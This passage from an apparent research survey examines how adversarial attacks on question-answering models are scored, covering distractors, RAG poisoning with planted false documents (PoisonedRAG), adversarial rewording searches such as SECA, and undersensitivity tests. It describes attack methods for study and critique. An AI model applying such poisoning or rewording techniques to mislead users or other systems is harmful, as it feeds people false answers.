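By these judgements, about a fifth of TASA's edits lost the gold answer. If the model's score had fallen from 1 to 0 on all of those examples, they would account for about 21 of the 37 points by which F1 fell. At least 16 points would remain as real errors, so TASA works even under this pessimistic assumption. Under the same assumption, lost answers could explain the whole drop in F1 for the older attacks. F1 fell by 10 points under TextFooler and 9 under T3, and the annotators rejected the gold answer in 20% and 14% of the examples. These bounds are rough because the scores after each attack cover only the questions for which it produced an edit.

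All three attacks probably preserve the correct answer more often than the annotators judged. T3 leaves the original passage in place and adds a sentence with little meaning, so it seems unlikely to destroy the answer in 14% of cases. Some of those rejections are probably annotator mistakes or faults in the questions. For example, the sample item in the annotators' instructions asks "When did Luther and his wife live?" and gives "The Black Cloister", a former monastery, as the answer. Cao and colleagues report no score for the unedited passages, so readers cannot subtract such cases. Jia and Liang's human test included the originals, so their 3.4-point fall is easier to interpret.

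### Distractors and recent language models

Distractors still reduce the accuracy of much newer models. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which a model must retrieve one numeric code from a long text containing others. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the other codes had a clearly different label, such as "backup code", in any quantity tested. Two decoys that were easier to confuse with the target cut accuracy to 33%, five cut it to 7%, and fifty cut it to zero. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, so a single answer moves it by almost 7 points, but the overall fall is too large to be chance.

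Distractor similarity also seems to matter for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), accuracy fell and the reasoning grew longer as distractors became more similar to the question. Longer distractors did not lengthen the output, which suggests that the models wrongly treated similar text as useful evidence. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) reports that even context with no evidence about the answer lowers a model's support for the correct answer. It links part of the effect to particular attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words the model draws on.

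Answer preservation is hard to guarantee because the decoys that lower a model's score most are those most like the target, which are also the most likely to mislead a careful reader. A low score on such a test is evidence against the model only if people can still find the right answer.

Researchers now often rely on automatic safeguards instead of human readers. In *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), the hard distractors are Wikipedia passages that a keyword search finds relevant to the question but that do not contain the answer. This filter is sensible, but a passage that omits the gold answer can still support a different one. The same paper found that string matching had wrongly rejected 36 of 200 answers on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. An evaluator who relied on string matching could blame the distractors for those rejections.

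*Adaptive Distraction* (2025) uses an LLM judge, which is prompted to decide whether the added distractions would change the answer to the original question. This tests answer preservation directly. The prompt template's heading, which describes the test as a measure of "semantic shift", is misleading because a distractor can add any number of new claims and still pass.

### When the passage states a falsehood

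An attacker can also make the passage false. Suppose that Lindqvist really did found the observatory in 1911, and the attacker changes the date in the passage to 1921. If the correct answer is whatever the passage supports, it is now 1921. If the correct answer is whatever is true, it is still 1911. The choice reverses the verdict on the model:

| The model's answer | If the passage decides | If the facts decide |
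| --- | --- | --- |
| 1921 | correct, so the attack failed | wrong, so the attack succeeded |
| 1911 | wrong, so the attack succeeded | correct, so the attack failed |

Researchers have built evaluations on both readings. In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) treat the answer supported by the passage as correct. For the counterfactual part of the benchmark, they had a language model write passages with invented evidence for wrong answers to school science questions. One question asks why a tree branch floats on water, and the accompanying passage explains that wood is magnetic. The gold answer is "Wood is magnetic". The prompt instructs the model being tested to use only the context.

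Without a passage, GPT-4o gave the true answer to 96.3% of these questions. With the false passages, it gave the answer the passages supported only 47.5% of the time, while people did so 95% of the time on a subset. Ming and colleagues treat the gap as a failure to stay faithful to the context. *HalluLens* (2025), a collection of hallucination tests that includes FaithEval, adopts the same standard.

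*PoisonedRAG* judges answers against the facts, so an attack succeeds if the model repeats the planted false answer. On the Natural Questions dataset, the attack succeeded 97% of the time against a system built on the language model PaLM 2. The system retrieved five texts per question, of which an average of 4.8 were planted. Nearly everything the model read supported the false answer, so most of the answers counted as successful attacks are correct by FaithEval's standard.

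A model that always followed its passages would get a perfect score on FaithEval but have no defence against planted documents. Ignoring the passages and answering from memory would protect it from planted documents, but it would then do badly on FaithEval. *RECALL*, a benchmark that gives models counterfactual information, penalises them when that information leads them to a wrong answer. Developers may not be able to meet both benchmarks' standards at once. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, argue that making a model more factual can make it less faithful to its context.

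The case for judging the answer against the passage is strongest when the model cannot tell that the passage is false. In one example from *PoisonedRAG*, the question is who runs OpenAI, and the planted text says that Tim Cook took over in a surprising change of leadership in 2024. People use retrieval partly to supply news that a model did not see in training, and a model that rejected every surprising report would also reject true ones. The successful attack shows that an outsider can control the text the system retrieves, but it is weaker evidence that the model is poor at reading comprehension.

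The user still gets a false answer, though, and someone who asks a search assistant who runs OpenAI wants the true answer. A claim about the whole system should therefore be judged against the facts. Even by that standard, a successful attack may not have replaced a correct answer. Without any planted documents, the system answered only 70% of the target questions correctly. The attack succeeded on 97% of them, so at least 27 of every 100 target questions were ones where the attack succeeded but the system would have been wrong anyway.

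A third verdict is possible if only some of the documents are false. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) restricts the attacker to one planted text per question, so the model may see the true answer beside the false one. Another part of FaithEval covers this situation by giving the model two documents that support different answers and a prompt to report any disagreement. The gold answer is "conflict", so both the true date and the planted one would be wrong.

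Jia and Liang require the answer a′ to be correct given the altered passage p′, so a false date in the passage changes the correct answer. An attacker who inserts one must also change the gold answer, or the example is invalid. This definition suits reading tests, where the instructions limit the model to the passage.

The choice also affects attacks that do not change the passage. Sharma and colleagues reworded FaithEval questions and judged the answers by their faithfulness to the false passages. One of their black-box attacks, adapted from SECA, succeeded on 46.7% to 70.3% of these questions across five commercial models. On ANAH-v2, a broad benchmark whose passages are not deliberately false, the range was 10% to 40%. In some of the FaithEval successes, the model may have stopped repeating the passage's falsehood and given the true answer. Their failure labels do not record whether an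 answer was true, so the published figures do not show how many of these "hallucinations" were accurate.

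## Preservation of meaning

Many researchers require the edited text to mean the same as the original, which is a stricter condition than answer preservation. They have tested this in at least five ways, listed here from the weakest evidence of equal meaning to the strongest.

| Notion | An edit passes if | Usual measurement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word overlap | the two texts share most of their words | F1, BLEU or METEOR |
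| Vector similarity | an encoder gives the two texts similar vectors | cosine above a threshold |
| Human-rated paraphrase | people judge that the two texts mean the same | share of edits that raters accept |
| Entailment in both directions | each text follows from the other | a trained classifier or an LLM judge |
| Same result when executed | both questions use the same cells of a table for the same answer | comparison of database queries |

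### Word overlap

The F1 score used for answers can also compare two versions of a question. BLEU, a machine translation score, counts matching runs of words, usually up to four words long. METEOR matches single words but also accepts synonyms and other forms of the same word. *Generating Semantically Valid Adversarial Questions for TableQA* (Zhu, Zhou and Xia, 2020) does not use BLEU to guide its attack because two questions can mean the same thing but share few words.

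For judging attacks, the opposite problem is more serious, as the edit from "founded" to "funded" showed. The first two rows below use examples from *SECA*, and the last two are cases B and A of the observatory example. (The F1 scores count the equals sign as a word.)

| Original | Edited | F1 | Same question? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the value of p in 24 = 2p? | What is the value of p in 24 = 3p? | 0.90 | no |
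| What is the value of p in 24 = 2p? | If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p? | 0.73 | yes |
| In what year was the observatory founded? | In what year did the observatory open? | 0.71 | no |
| In what year was the observatory founded? | When was the observatory established? | 0.50 | yes |

For both originals, the edit that changes the question's meaning scores higher than the one that preserves it. A limit on the number of changed words would therefore favour the wrong edits here.

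### Vector similarity above a threshold

A sentence encoder is a neural network that turns a sentence into a vector, typically a list of several hundred numbers. Its training gives sentences with related meanings similar vectors. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The researcher picks a threshold ε and accepts an edit only if the cosine is at least ε.

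Yu and Rieser (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Visual Dialog*, included such a threshold in their definition of success. They replaced words in questions that models answer about a picture during a conversation. An attack succeeds only if the model is right before the edit and wrong after it, the cosine is at least ε, the new text is grammatical, and people still give the original answer. Yu and Rieser initially set ε to 0.5, which allows an angle of up to 60 degrees between the vectors. The average cosine in their main experiments was about 0.74.

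The questions in that dataset average 6.2 words, and the attacks replaced about 17% of the words, or roughly one per question. One word can carry most of the meaning of so short a question. In "What color?", an attacker who skips common words can replace only "color", the word that determines what the question is about.

No value of the threshold ε is obviously right, and a value that suits one encoder may be too loose for another. Morris and colleagues tightened the weak thresholds used in attacks on text classifiers.

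A higher threshold doesn't solve the problem, because very similar questions can have different answers. In the equation pair from *SECA*, "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" and the version with 3p have the same form and topic, so a similarity measure would rate them as close, but the answers are 12 and 8. If a model correctly answers 8 to the second question, a scorer who still expects 12 will record a successful attack. In one of *SECA*'s printed successes, the model also answers 8, but to the question about doubling p, which is a real error because the correct answer is still 12.

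Case B has the same problem in ordinary language. People use "founded" and "opened" in similar contexts, so an encoder would probably give the two observatory questions similar vectors, even though an observatory can open years after its founding.

Some encoders also ignore word order. SIMILE, the cosine score that Zhu and colleagues chose over BLEU, treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words. It would therefore give a perfect score to the pair "Did Hungary beat France?" and "Did France beat Hungary?"

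### Human-rated paraphrases

People notice many of these differences. An early method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), which Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020) describe in *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, made human judgement part of the attack. They paraphrased sentences by translating them into a foreign language and back, then extracted general rewriting rules from the results. People judged whether the rules preserved meaning. The experiments included reading comprehension, questions about images and sentiment analysis.

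Checking rules takes less work than checking every edited question, but a rule that is harmless in one question can change the meaning of another. For example, replacing "founded" with "opened" might not matter in a question about a corner shop.

Wu and colleagues had people check a random sample of 100 machine-edited passages from SQuAD. Replacing a quarter of the words with their nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors preserved the meaning in 65% of cases, while paraphrasing whole sentences with a translation system preserved it in 83%. In one example, the word swaps turned "microscopic conservative forces" into "insects conservative troops". "Troops" is a reasonable substitute for "forces" in a text about war, but not in this passage about physics.

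They then made the paraphrases adversarial by finding the five words in each passage that most affected the model's prediction and having the system paraphrase the passage without them. On 1,000 SQuAD examples, average F1 fell from 89.96 to 84.55. If F1 fell from 100 to 0 on each failed example, failures on about 5% of the examples would account for this drop. The ordinary paraphrases had changed the meaning 17% of the time, and banning the most important words probably makes such changes more common. Changes in meaning might therefore explain much of the drop, although not all of them remove the answer.

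Their printed example of a successful attack does not preserve the passage's meaning. The question is "Who led the Broncos with 105 receptions?" The original passage credits Demaryius Thomas with 105 receptions for 1,304 yards. The paraphrase has him "leading a team of 1,304 yards" and omits the receptions. The model then names another player, but the passage it was given no longer contains the fact the question asks about.

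Researchers who attacked text classifiers had similar trouble with synonyms. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reports that some types of invalid substitution are hard to detect from the cosine between word vectors. This evidence comes from outside QA, but QA attacks such as Yu and Rieser's use the same methods to find synonyms. Yu and Rieser note that some of the replacements are only other forms or spellings of the same word, not synonyms.

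### Entailment in both directions

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Questions are neither true nor false, so this definition doesn't apply to them directly. Two questions can instead be treated as equivalent if a full answer to either one also answers the other.

Case A passes, because anyone who knows when the observatory was founded knows when it was established. Case B fails in both directions. "In what century was the observatory founded?" fails in only one direction, because the year determines the century but not the reverse. A test that checked only whether the year determines the century would accept this edit. A model that answered "the twentieth" would then disagree with the gold answer, 1911, even though it was correct.

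To compute entailment, researchers use a classifier trained on labelled pairs of sentences or ask an LLM judge. Either way, they must decide what background information the judgment can rely on. Suppose the edited question is "When did Mara Lindqvist set up the observatory?" A strict judge given only the two questions would reject this edit because it adds a claim about the founder that the original lacks. But the edit is a good paraphrase for a reader who has the passage, because that reader already knows who founded the observatory.

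### The same result when executed

Questions about tables allow a more exact test, because a database query can produce the answer. Zhu and colleagues attacked a model that turns questions into SQL, the standard language for such queries. They used WikiSQL, a dataset that pairs about 80,000 questions about some 24,000 Wikipedia tables with SQL queries. They consider an edited question valid if a person could express it and the original with the same query.

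One item in the dataset asks for the bronze value associated with ranks over 5 in a medal table. The query selects the "Bronze" column from rows where "Rank" is greater than 5. Only Poland's row qualifies, so the result is 1.

Comparing only the results would be a weak test, because a question about Hungary, whose medal total is also 1, would count as equivalent. Requiring the same answer cell is not enough either. "How many bronze medals did Poland win?" leads to the same cell, but it finds the row by nation instead of rank, so the two questions could have different answers if another country had come sixth. A strict test requires both questions to lead to the same query, or at least to the same result however the table is filled in.

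In practice, Zhu and colleagues relied on human judgement here too. They considered writing queries too difficult and error-prone for annotators, so they had three annotators decide whether the original and edited questions use the same columns and rows of the table to reach the same answer. The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.61. They checked edits of 100 questions for each method, so their verdicts can be compared with the automatic scores.

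The first two methods in the table below replace a single word, and in the second, the new word must be among the ten nearest neighbours of the old one. The other two write a whole new question from the SQL query. Wseq-S is trained only to preserve the meaning and write well, whereas SAGE, the paper's main attack, is also trained to make the target model fail. The flip rate is the share of edited questions that keep all the required names and lead the model to a wrong query.

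| Method | BLEU | SIMILE | Valid according to people | Flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one-word replacement | 79.3 | 87.4 | 20.3% | 49.5% |
| Nearest-neighbour replacement | 80.4 | 93.3 | 64.0% | 23.8% |
| Wseq-S | 36.1 | 84.3 | 90.3% | 7.8% |
| SAGE | 33.5 | 82.4 | 78.7% | 17.6% |

The one-word edits have higher similarity scores than the rewritten questions, but people accept the edits less often. A researcher who required an average SIMILE score of at least 85 would keep both one-word methods and discard the two that people preferred.

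Zhu and colleagues' figures don't quite establish their conclusion that SAGE produces the most "real" adversarial questions of all the methods. If the questions that fooled the model were valid at the same rate as all edited questions, about 15% of the nearest-neighbour edits would be both valid and successful, against 14% for SAGE. This assumption probably inflates the figure for the one-word edits, because an edit that changes the meaning is more likely to change the query. Settling this would require human ratings of the successful edits alone.

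Even this kind of test can leave doubt about individual questions. In one example, the original question asks for "the sum of wins after 1999", so the correct query adds up the wins column. SAGE rewrote the question as "How many wins have a year later than 1999?", and the model produced a query that counts entries. The annotators judged the two questions equivalent, which makes the model's query an error. But the new wording is clumsy, and a person could reasonably read it as a request for a count.

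### How SECA searches for equivalent questions

Liang, Peng and colleagues built *SECA* (2025) around the stricter notion of equivalence. A rewording of the question is feasible only if it meets all five of these criteria:

- The original and the new question entail each other.
- The new question adds no information beyond the original and its answer options.
- It omits no essential information.
- It preserves the original meaning.
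- It has the same correct answer.

The criteria overlap. Two questions that entail each other should also meet most of the other criteria, the last of which is answer preservation. Listing the criteria separately may still help an LLM judge detect a problem. The second criterion excludes what the paper calls a trivial attack, such as putting "Respond falsely:" in front of the question, because a model that then answers wrongly has followed its instructions.

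SECA divides the work between two language models. The proposer, GPT-4.1-Nano, is fast and cheap and writes the rewordings. The checker, GPT-4.1-Mini, is stronger and more expensive, and it decides whether a rewording meets the five criteria. It sees the answer options and the correct answer to the original question, which Liang and colleagues supply to make the decision easier. The search starts with three copies of the original question and repeats these steps for up to 30 rounds:

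1. The proposer writes three rewordings of each of the three current candidates. Randomly chosen verbs and styles in its instructions encourage variety.
2. SECA measures how probable each rewording makes a chosen wrong option and drops those that do no better than the best candidate so far.
3. The checker compares each remaining rewording with the original question and rejects any that fails a criterion.
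4. The three most effective candidates go on to the next round.

Comparing each candidate with the original in step 3 matters because the proposer rewrites earlier rewordings, so small changes in meaning could otherwise build up over the rounds. The paper's printed sequence of candidates suggests that some drift still passes this check. It starts with "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" and later includes "Which historical plant is acknowledged as the ancestor of modern maize?" The later question drops "wild", so an early cultivated maize could also answer it. Strictly, the two questions do not entail each other, although the four answer options may well leave only one sensible choice.

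Liang and colleagues took their questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. After the filtering described earlier, 347 questions from 16 subjects remained. According to an appendix, the thirty-try success rates already given for the two Llama models and Qwen-2.5-7B come from a subset of 218 questions.

In the wider tests, success varied by subject, ranging for GPT-4.1-Nano from 7% on machine learning to 61% on mathematics. Liang and colleagues suggest that factual recall questions are harder to attack this way than reasoning questions. They also found that the successful search usually made questions longer and their vocabulary more varied, which might obscure what is being asked. Longer rewordings also give the proposer more opportunities to change the meaning slightly.

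The paper reports a semantic equivalence error of 0.00 for SECA on all three models. This is not independent evidence that the rewordings preserve meaning, because the checker that computes the error also filtered the candidates during the search. The search could return only rewordings that the checker had accepted.

### Errors in SECA's equivalence check

Liang and colleagues compared the checker's verdicts with independent evidence, the verdicts of two human annotators. Precision is the share of pairs accepted by the checker that a human also accepts, and recall is the share of pairs accepted by a human that the checker also accepts.

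| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator A | 0.865 | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.735 |
| Annotator B | 0.808 | 0.677 | 1.000 | 0.629 |

Neither the main text nor the appendix gives the number of pairs. The smallest sample that fits all of these scores is 52 pairs, of which the checker accepted 31. Annotator A would then have agreed with 24 of the 31 acceptances and annotator B with 21. With a sample that small, the precision would be quite uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of about 0.60 to 0.89 for A and 0.50 to 0.81 for B.

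Liang and colleagues regard the results as support for using the checker. They acknowledge that it wrongly accepted some pairs but point out that it wrongly rejected none. Kappa values of 0.735 and 0.629 usually count as substantial agreement. The annotators disagreed with each other on at least a tenth of the pairs the checker accepted, so some of its apparent mistakes are probably borderline cases.

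This is a fair defence of the checker as a general judge of equivalence, but a weaker one of the attack success rate. Perfect recall helps the attacker because the search loses no good rewordings. Readers of the success rate want to know how many of the counted rewordings were equivalent, which depends on precision. Kappa treats both kinds of error alike, so a checker can have a respectable kappa and still let through many invalid attacks.

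As an illustration, suppose that the precision from the human check also held among the successful attacks. Multiplying each reported rate by it gives the share of questions with a valid success:

| Target model | Reported success | With precision 0.774 | With precision 0.677 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-3B | 80.3% | 62.1% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 81.2% | 62.9% | 55.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 36.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% |

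The assumption could be wrong in either direction, so these aren't corrected results. It is too pessimistic where the search found no improvement and returned the original question, since the meaning is then unchanged. But there are good reasons to expect that invalid rewordings are more likely than valid ones to make the model appear to fail, and if so, the assumption is too optimistic about them.

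An edit that changes the correct answer often produces a different answer from a model that reads it properly. Let π be the precision among all accepted rewordings. If an invalid rewording is r times as likely as a valid one to be counted as a success, the precision among successes is

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi + r(1 - \pi)}$$

With r = 1, this equals π. With r = 2, the two precisions fall to 0.63 and 0.51, which would reduce the 80.3% for Llama-3-3B to about 51% or 41%. The value 2 is only an example, since nobody has measured r for SECA.

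The search makes the problem worse by giving the checker many chances to be wrong. The checker accepted a quarter of the pairs that annotator A judged not equivalent. If its mistakes were independent, it would accept at least one of ten invalid rewordings about 94% of the time (1 − 0.75^10).

SECA can generate up to 270 rewordings per question, and the checker is applied only to those that already raise the probability of the wrong option. If a rewording does this by changing the question's meaning and the checker misses the change, the search will tend to keep that rewording and build on it. Similar rewordings are likely to get similar verdicts, so the checker's mistakes are probably not independent, and the chance of at least one mistake may be lower than if they were.

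SAGE provides some direct evidence that optimizing questions to fool a model damages their meaning. When Zhu and colleagues added the attack to the training of Wseq-S, the share of valid questions fell from 90.3% to 78.7%. The average SIMILE score, an automatic measure, fell by only about two points, so it barely reflected the drop in validity. They interpret this as a sign that the two objectives are not perfectly aligned.

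### A check on successful edits only

The uncertainty about r disappears if people check the edits counted as successes. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports such a check for MASTER, an attack that rewords mathematics problems. One language model rewrites the problem, and another, the verifier, checks that the core meaning is the same and that the target model's answer is wrong. The rewriter can try again after seeing the verifier's feedback, so this search could also exploit a weak verifier.

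To choose a verifier, Hou and colleagues had three annotators check 150 successful edits for each of two models and decide by majority vote. The annotators confirmed 98.0% of the successes accepted by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 90.7% of those accepted by GPT-4o-mini. Hou and colleagues chose Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the annotators confirmed 117 of 120 further successes.

An LLM judge can therefore be reliable even under an adversarial search. However, the high precision may partly reflect an easier task, because MASTER requires only that the core meaning and the correct answer stay the same. In one of its examples, the original problem is to find the cost of 16 glasses when every second glass is discounted. The new version adds a $10 vase to the purchase, with an instruction to ignore it. LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct works out the correct price of $64 but then mistakenly adds the vase. The edit is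 valid by MASTER's rule, but SECA's second criterion would exclude it because the vase is new information.

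## Unchanged answers to changed questions

In case D of the observatory example, the attacker asks "In what year was the telescope installed?" instead of when the observatory was founded. The model still answers 1911, although the passage gives 1914. An attack such as *SECA*, which accepts only equivalent questions, would discard this edit before scoring the answer. Some researchers instead look for edits that change the correct answer but not the model's.

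*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) defines both kinds of failure for text classifiers, but the definitions carry over to QA. Let x be an example that the model F answers correctly, x′ its edited version, and h(x) a careful human reader's answer to x.

$$\text{oversensitivity:} \quad h(x') = h(x) \;\text{ and }\; F(x') \neq F(x)$$

$$\text{undersensitivity:} \quad h(x') \neq h(x) \;\text{ and }\; F(x') = F(x)$$

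Chen and colleagues call these inputs "fickle" and "obstinate" examples. Other researchers call undersensitivity "overstability", but that term can also refer to a cause instead of an outcome. Jia and Liang, for example, use it to explain why distractors change a model's answer.

| | The model's answer stays the same | The model's answer changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The correct answer stays the same** | no failure | oversensitivity (case A) |
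| **The correct answer changes** | undersensitivity (case D) | correct if the new answer is 1914, an ordinary error if it is 1923 |

A test that counts only changed answers can't record case D, and comparing the answer with the original gold answer doesn't help. If the evaluator keeps 1911 as the gold answer, the model's mistake scores as correct, and a model that rightly answers 1914 scores as wrong. The evaluator has to judge the answer against the edited question. To detect undersensitivity, though, the evaluator needs to know only that 1911 is no longer correct.

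### Swapped names and words

In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) attacked a BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0, which meant the model could reply that a question had no answer. Their program changes the question by replacing either a name with another of the same type or a word with another of the same part of speech. In "Who patronized the monks in Italy?", for example, it might replace "Italy" with "Las Vegas" or "patronized" with "betrayed".

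An attack succeeds if the model gives the same answer ŷ with a higher probability than before:

$$P(\hat{y} \mid x') > P(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

For example, the model answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability when asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack. Changing "Fort Caroline" to "Robert Oppenheimer" in the question raised the probability to 99%.

The condition on probability makes the test stricter because it excludes edits that leave the answer unchanged but lower the model's confidence. A user who sees only the answer would be misled in those cases too, so the reported rates understate how often the answer persists. But the test is looser than Chen and colleagues' definition in that the original answer need not be correct. On the questions where the attack succeeded, the model's exact match before the edit was 56.4%, compared with 73.0% on the whole evaluation set.

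The success rate is the share of questions for which the search finds at least one such edit, excluding questions to which the model replied "no answer". A single word swap drawn from 32 random candidates succeeded on more than 60% of questions, and a larger search raised the rate to 95%. Name swaps succeeded on 34% of questions with the smallest search and on 54.7% with up to six swaps and 256 candidates at each step.

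A swap does not always change the correct answer, since the new word may be a synonym. Welbl and colleagues therefore inspected 100 successful attacks of each type, counting a swap as valid if the edited question had a different answer or none. They judged 84% of the name swaps valid, but only 51% of the word swaps. Of the word swaps, 24% made no sense ("Who built the monks?"), 15% kept the same correct answer and 10% had a syntax error.

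This check covers only successful attacks, so its results can be used to correct the success rates directly. Multiplying 95% by 0.51 and 54.7% by 0.84 gives about 48% for word swaps and 46% for name swaps, so the word swaps' lead of 40 points almost disappears. Both corrected rates are probably too low, because the search stopped at the first success and a question with an invalid edit may also have had a valid one.

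### Input reduction

Two years earlier, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, had removed words from questions instead of replacing them. They define the importance of a word as the fall in the model's confidence in its answer y when the word is missing:

$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

Here f is the probability the model gives to y, and x₋ᵢ is the question without word i. The procedure, called input reduction, repeatedly deletes the least important words as long as the model selects exactly the same words from the passage.

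On SQuAD, input reduction shortened questions to an average of 2.27 words. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", yet the model still gave the correct answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Because input reduction keeps the answer by design, it has no meaningful success rate, and the finding is how few of the question's words the model needed to give the same answer.

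Feng and colleagues checked whether the reduced questions had lost their meaning by giving 200 of them to crowdworkers. The workers' F1 was 31.72, compared with 80.58 for workers who saw the full questions. Other workers compared each reduced question with the full question cut at random to the same length, and preferred the reduced question only 53.7% of the time.

It isn't obvious what the model should have done with "did". It had been trained on the first version of SQuAD, in which every question has an answer, so it could only choose some part of the passage. The workers' score also suggests that people could sometimes guess the answer from the passage. Welbl and colleagues raise this difficulty with unnatural text, which is one reason they attack with complete questions.

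The early steps of a reduction are more informative than the last one. In one example, the passage gives the places where the Panthers and the Broncos each practised, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The reduction removes "Broncos" first. The question then has no definite answer, but the model's confidence hardly changes.

### Altered and unanswerable questions for language models

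More recent work uses such edits to test large language models, often with mathematics problems. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and had 12 PhD students write two new versions of each. The original method solves the simple version but not the hard one. Both change the original text as little as possible but have a different correct answer. A second annotator checked every answer.

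The table shows accuracy in percent for three of the 18 models and the average across all 18. The models date from early 2025 or before, so these scores don't describe current systems.

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Average of 18 models | 54.0 | 51.5 | 34.1 |

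Lower accuracy on changed questions doesn't by itself show undersensitivity, because a model can also reach a new wrong answer. Huang and colleagues counted how often models repeated the correct answer to the original question. For 15 of the 18 models, these repeats made up less than 10% of the errors on the hard versions.

One of these errors occurred on a problem about ten people at a round table, three of whom give a presentation. The original problem asks for the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, they present in a specific order, and the first and third presenters must both sit next to the second. The correct answer is 1/36, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1/12. In 20 repeated trials, it was right half the time, and only 30% of its wrong answers were 1/12, so a single unchanged answer can be partly due to chance.

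Counting repeated answers also misses some related errors. Another problem originally asked for all integer solutions of an equation, and the edited version asks for the smallest. O1-mini sometimes gave both 10 and 13 when the answer was 10. Neither number is the old answer, but the model was still following the old instruction. Huang and colleagues estimate that 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's came from carrying over something from the original problem, but they base this on only 20 errors per model, so the percentages represent eight and five errors.

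*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) reviews several other benchmarks of altered mathematics problems. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tests for both failures on the same questions, in 11 languages. One edit changes a single number so that the old answer becomes wrong, and the score is how often the model still gives the old answer. The other edit paraphrases the question, and the score is accuracy. This design closely matches the two definitions, but both scores allow ten tries per question, so the model has ten chances to give the old answer.

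An edit can also make a question unanswerable. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer definitively. Three of the datasets contain mathematics and science problems with everything before the final question deleted. For example, "Ana buys 3 boxes of 12 pens. How many pens does she have?" would become "How many pens does she have?" This resembles input reduction, except that the remaining question is good English and the models are free to respond that information is missing.

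The main measure is abstention recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstained. It ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a medical dataset. Larger Llama models did hardly better than smaller ones. An LLM judge decided which responses counted as abstentions. It was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample, so small differences between models may not be real.

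Abstention recall doesn't measure undersensitivity directly either, because a model that fails to abstain may invent the missing numbers and arrive at a different answer. Kirichenko and colleagues often saw models invent missing context. The three edited datasets also contain the original questions, so an evaluator could check how often a model gives the original answer to the edited question.

### Attack or new test question

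One could object that a question with a different correct answer is a new question, and that a model that gets it wrong has made an ordinary mistake. Results from *MATH-Perturb* partly support this. Average accuracy fell by only 2.5 points when the edit changed the answer but not the method, and by about 20 points when it changed both. Most of the fall on the hard versions therefore seems to come from the new method, and Huang and colleagues say that those problems are more difficult.

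The objection is weaker when the evaluator compares each edited question with its original. A model can get a difficult problem wrong in many ways, so giving exactly the original's answer is suspicious. The comparison can also reveal that a model has memorised problems. MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model, solved 32.3% of the problems that came from MATH's training set but only 7.3% of their simple versions. It solved 5.2% of the problems from the test set and 7.8% of their simple versions. Results on the simple versions alone would have shown that the model was weak, but not that its success on the training problems depended on their exact form.

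Defenders can also reply that these attacks expose the same reliance on surface cues as other attacks. Welbl and colleagues trained BERT on questions with randomly swapped names, labelled as unanswerable. Its F1 on Jia and Liang's AddSent rose from 66.0 to 70.3, although the training included no distractors.

They also trained models on passages that contained only one number, date or person that could be the answer, so a model could answer correctly while ignoring most of the question. On test passages with several candidates, adding the swapped questions to the training data raised F1 from 48.0 to 58.9 for numbers, with smaller gains for dates and people. This is good evidence that keeping the old answer and choosing the wrong candidate have a common cause. An edited question is worth calling an attack if the evaluator reports how often the model keeps its old answer, because an attack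 that only lowers accuracy is hard to distinguish from a harder test.

### Training against one failure

A developer can train a model to keep its answer when the wording of a question changes slightly, but some small edits change the correct answer. If a model correctly answers 1911 to "In what year was the observatory founded?" and gives the same answer to every question within a few letters of that one, it will also answer 1911 to "In what year was the observatory funded?", which may have a different answer.

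Chen and colleagues measured this effect in text classification, not QA. One of their tasks was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They attacked BERT by swapping in synonyms, which succeeded if the label changed, and by swapping in a single antonym, which succeeded if the label stayed the same.

| Training | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
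| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| SAFER (random synonym swaps) | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| A2T (adversarial training) | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| Balanced (synonyms and antonyms) | 25.7% | 34.3% |

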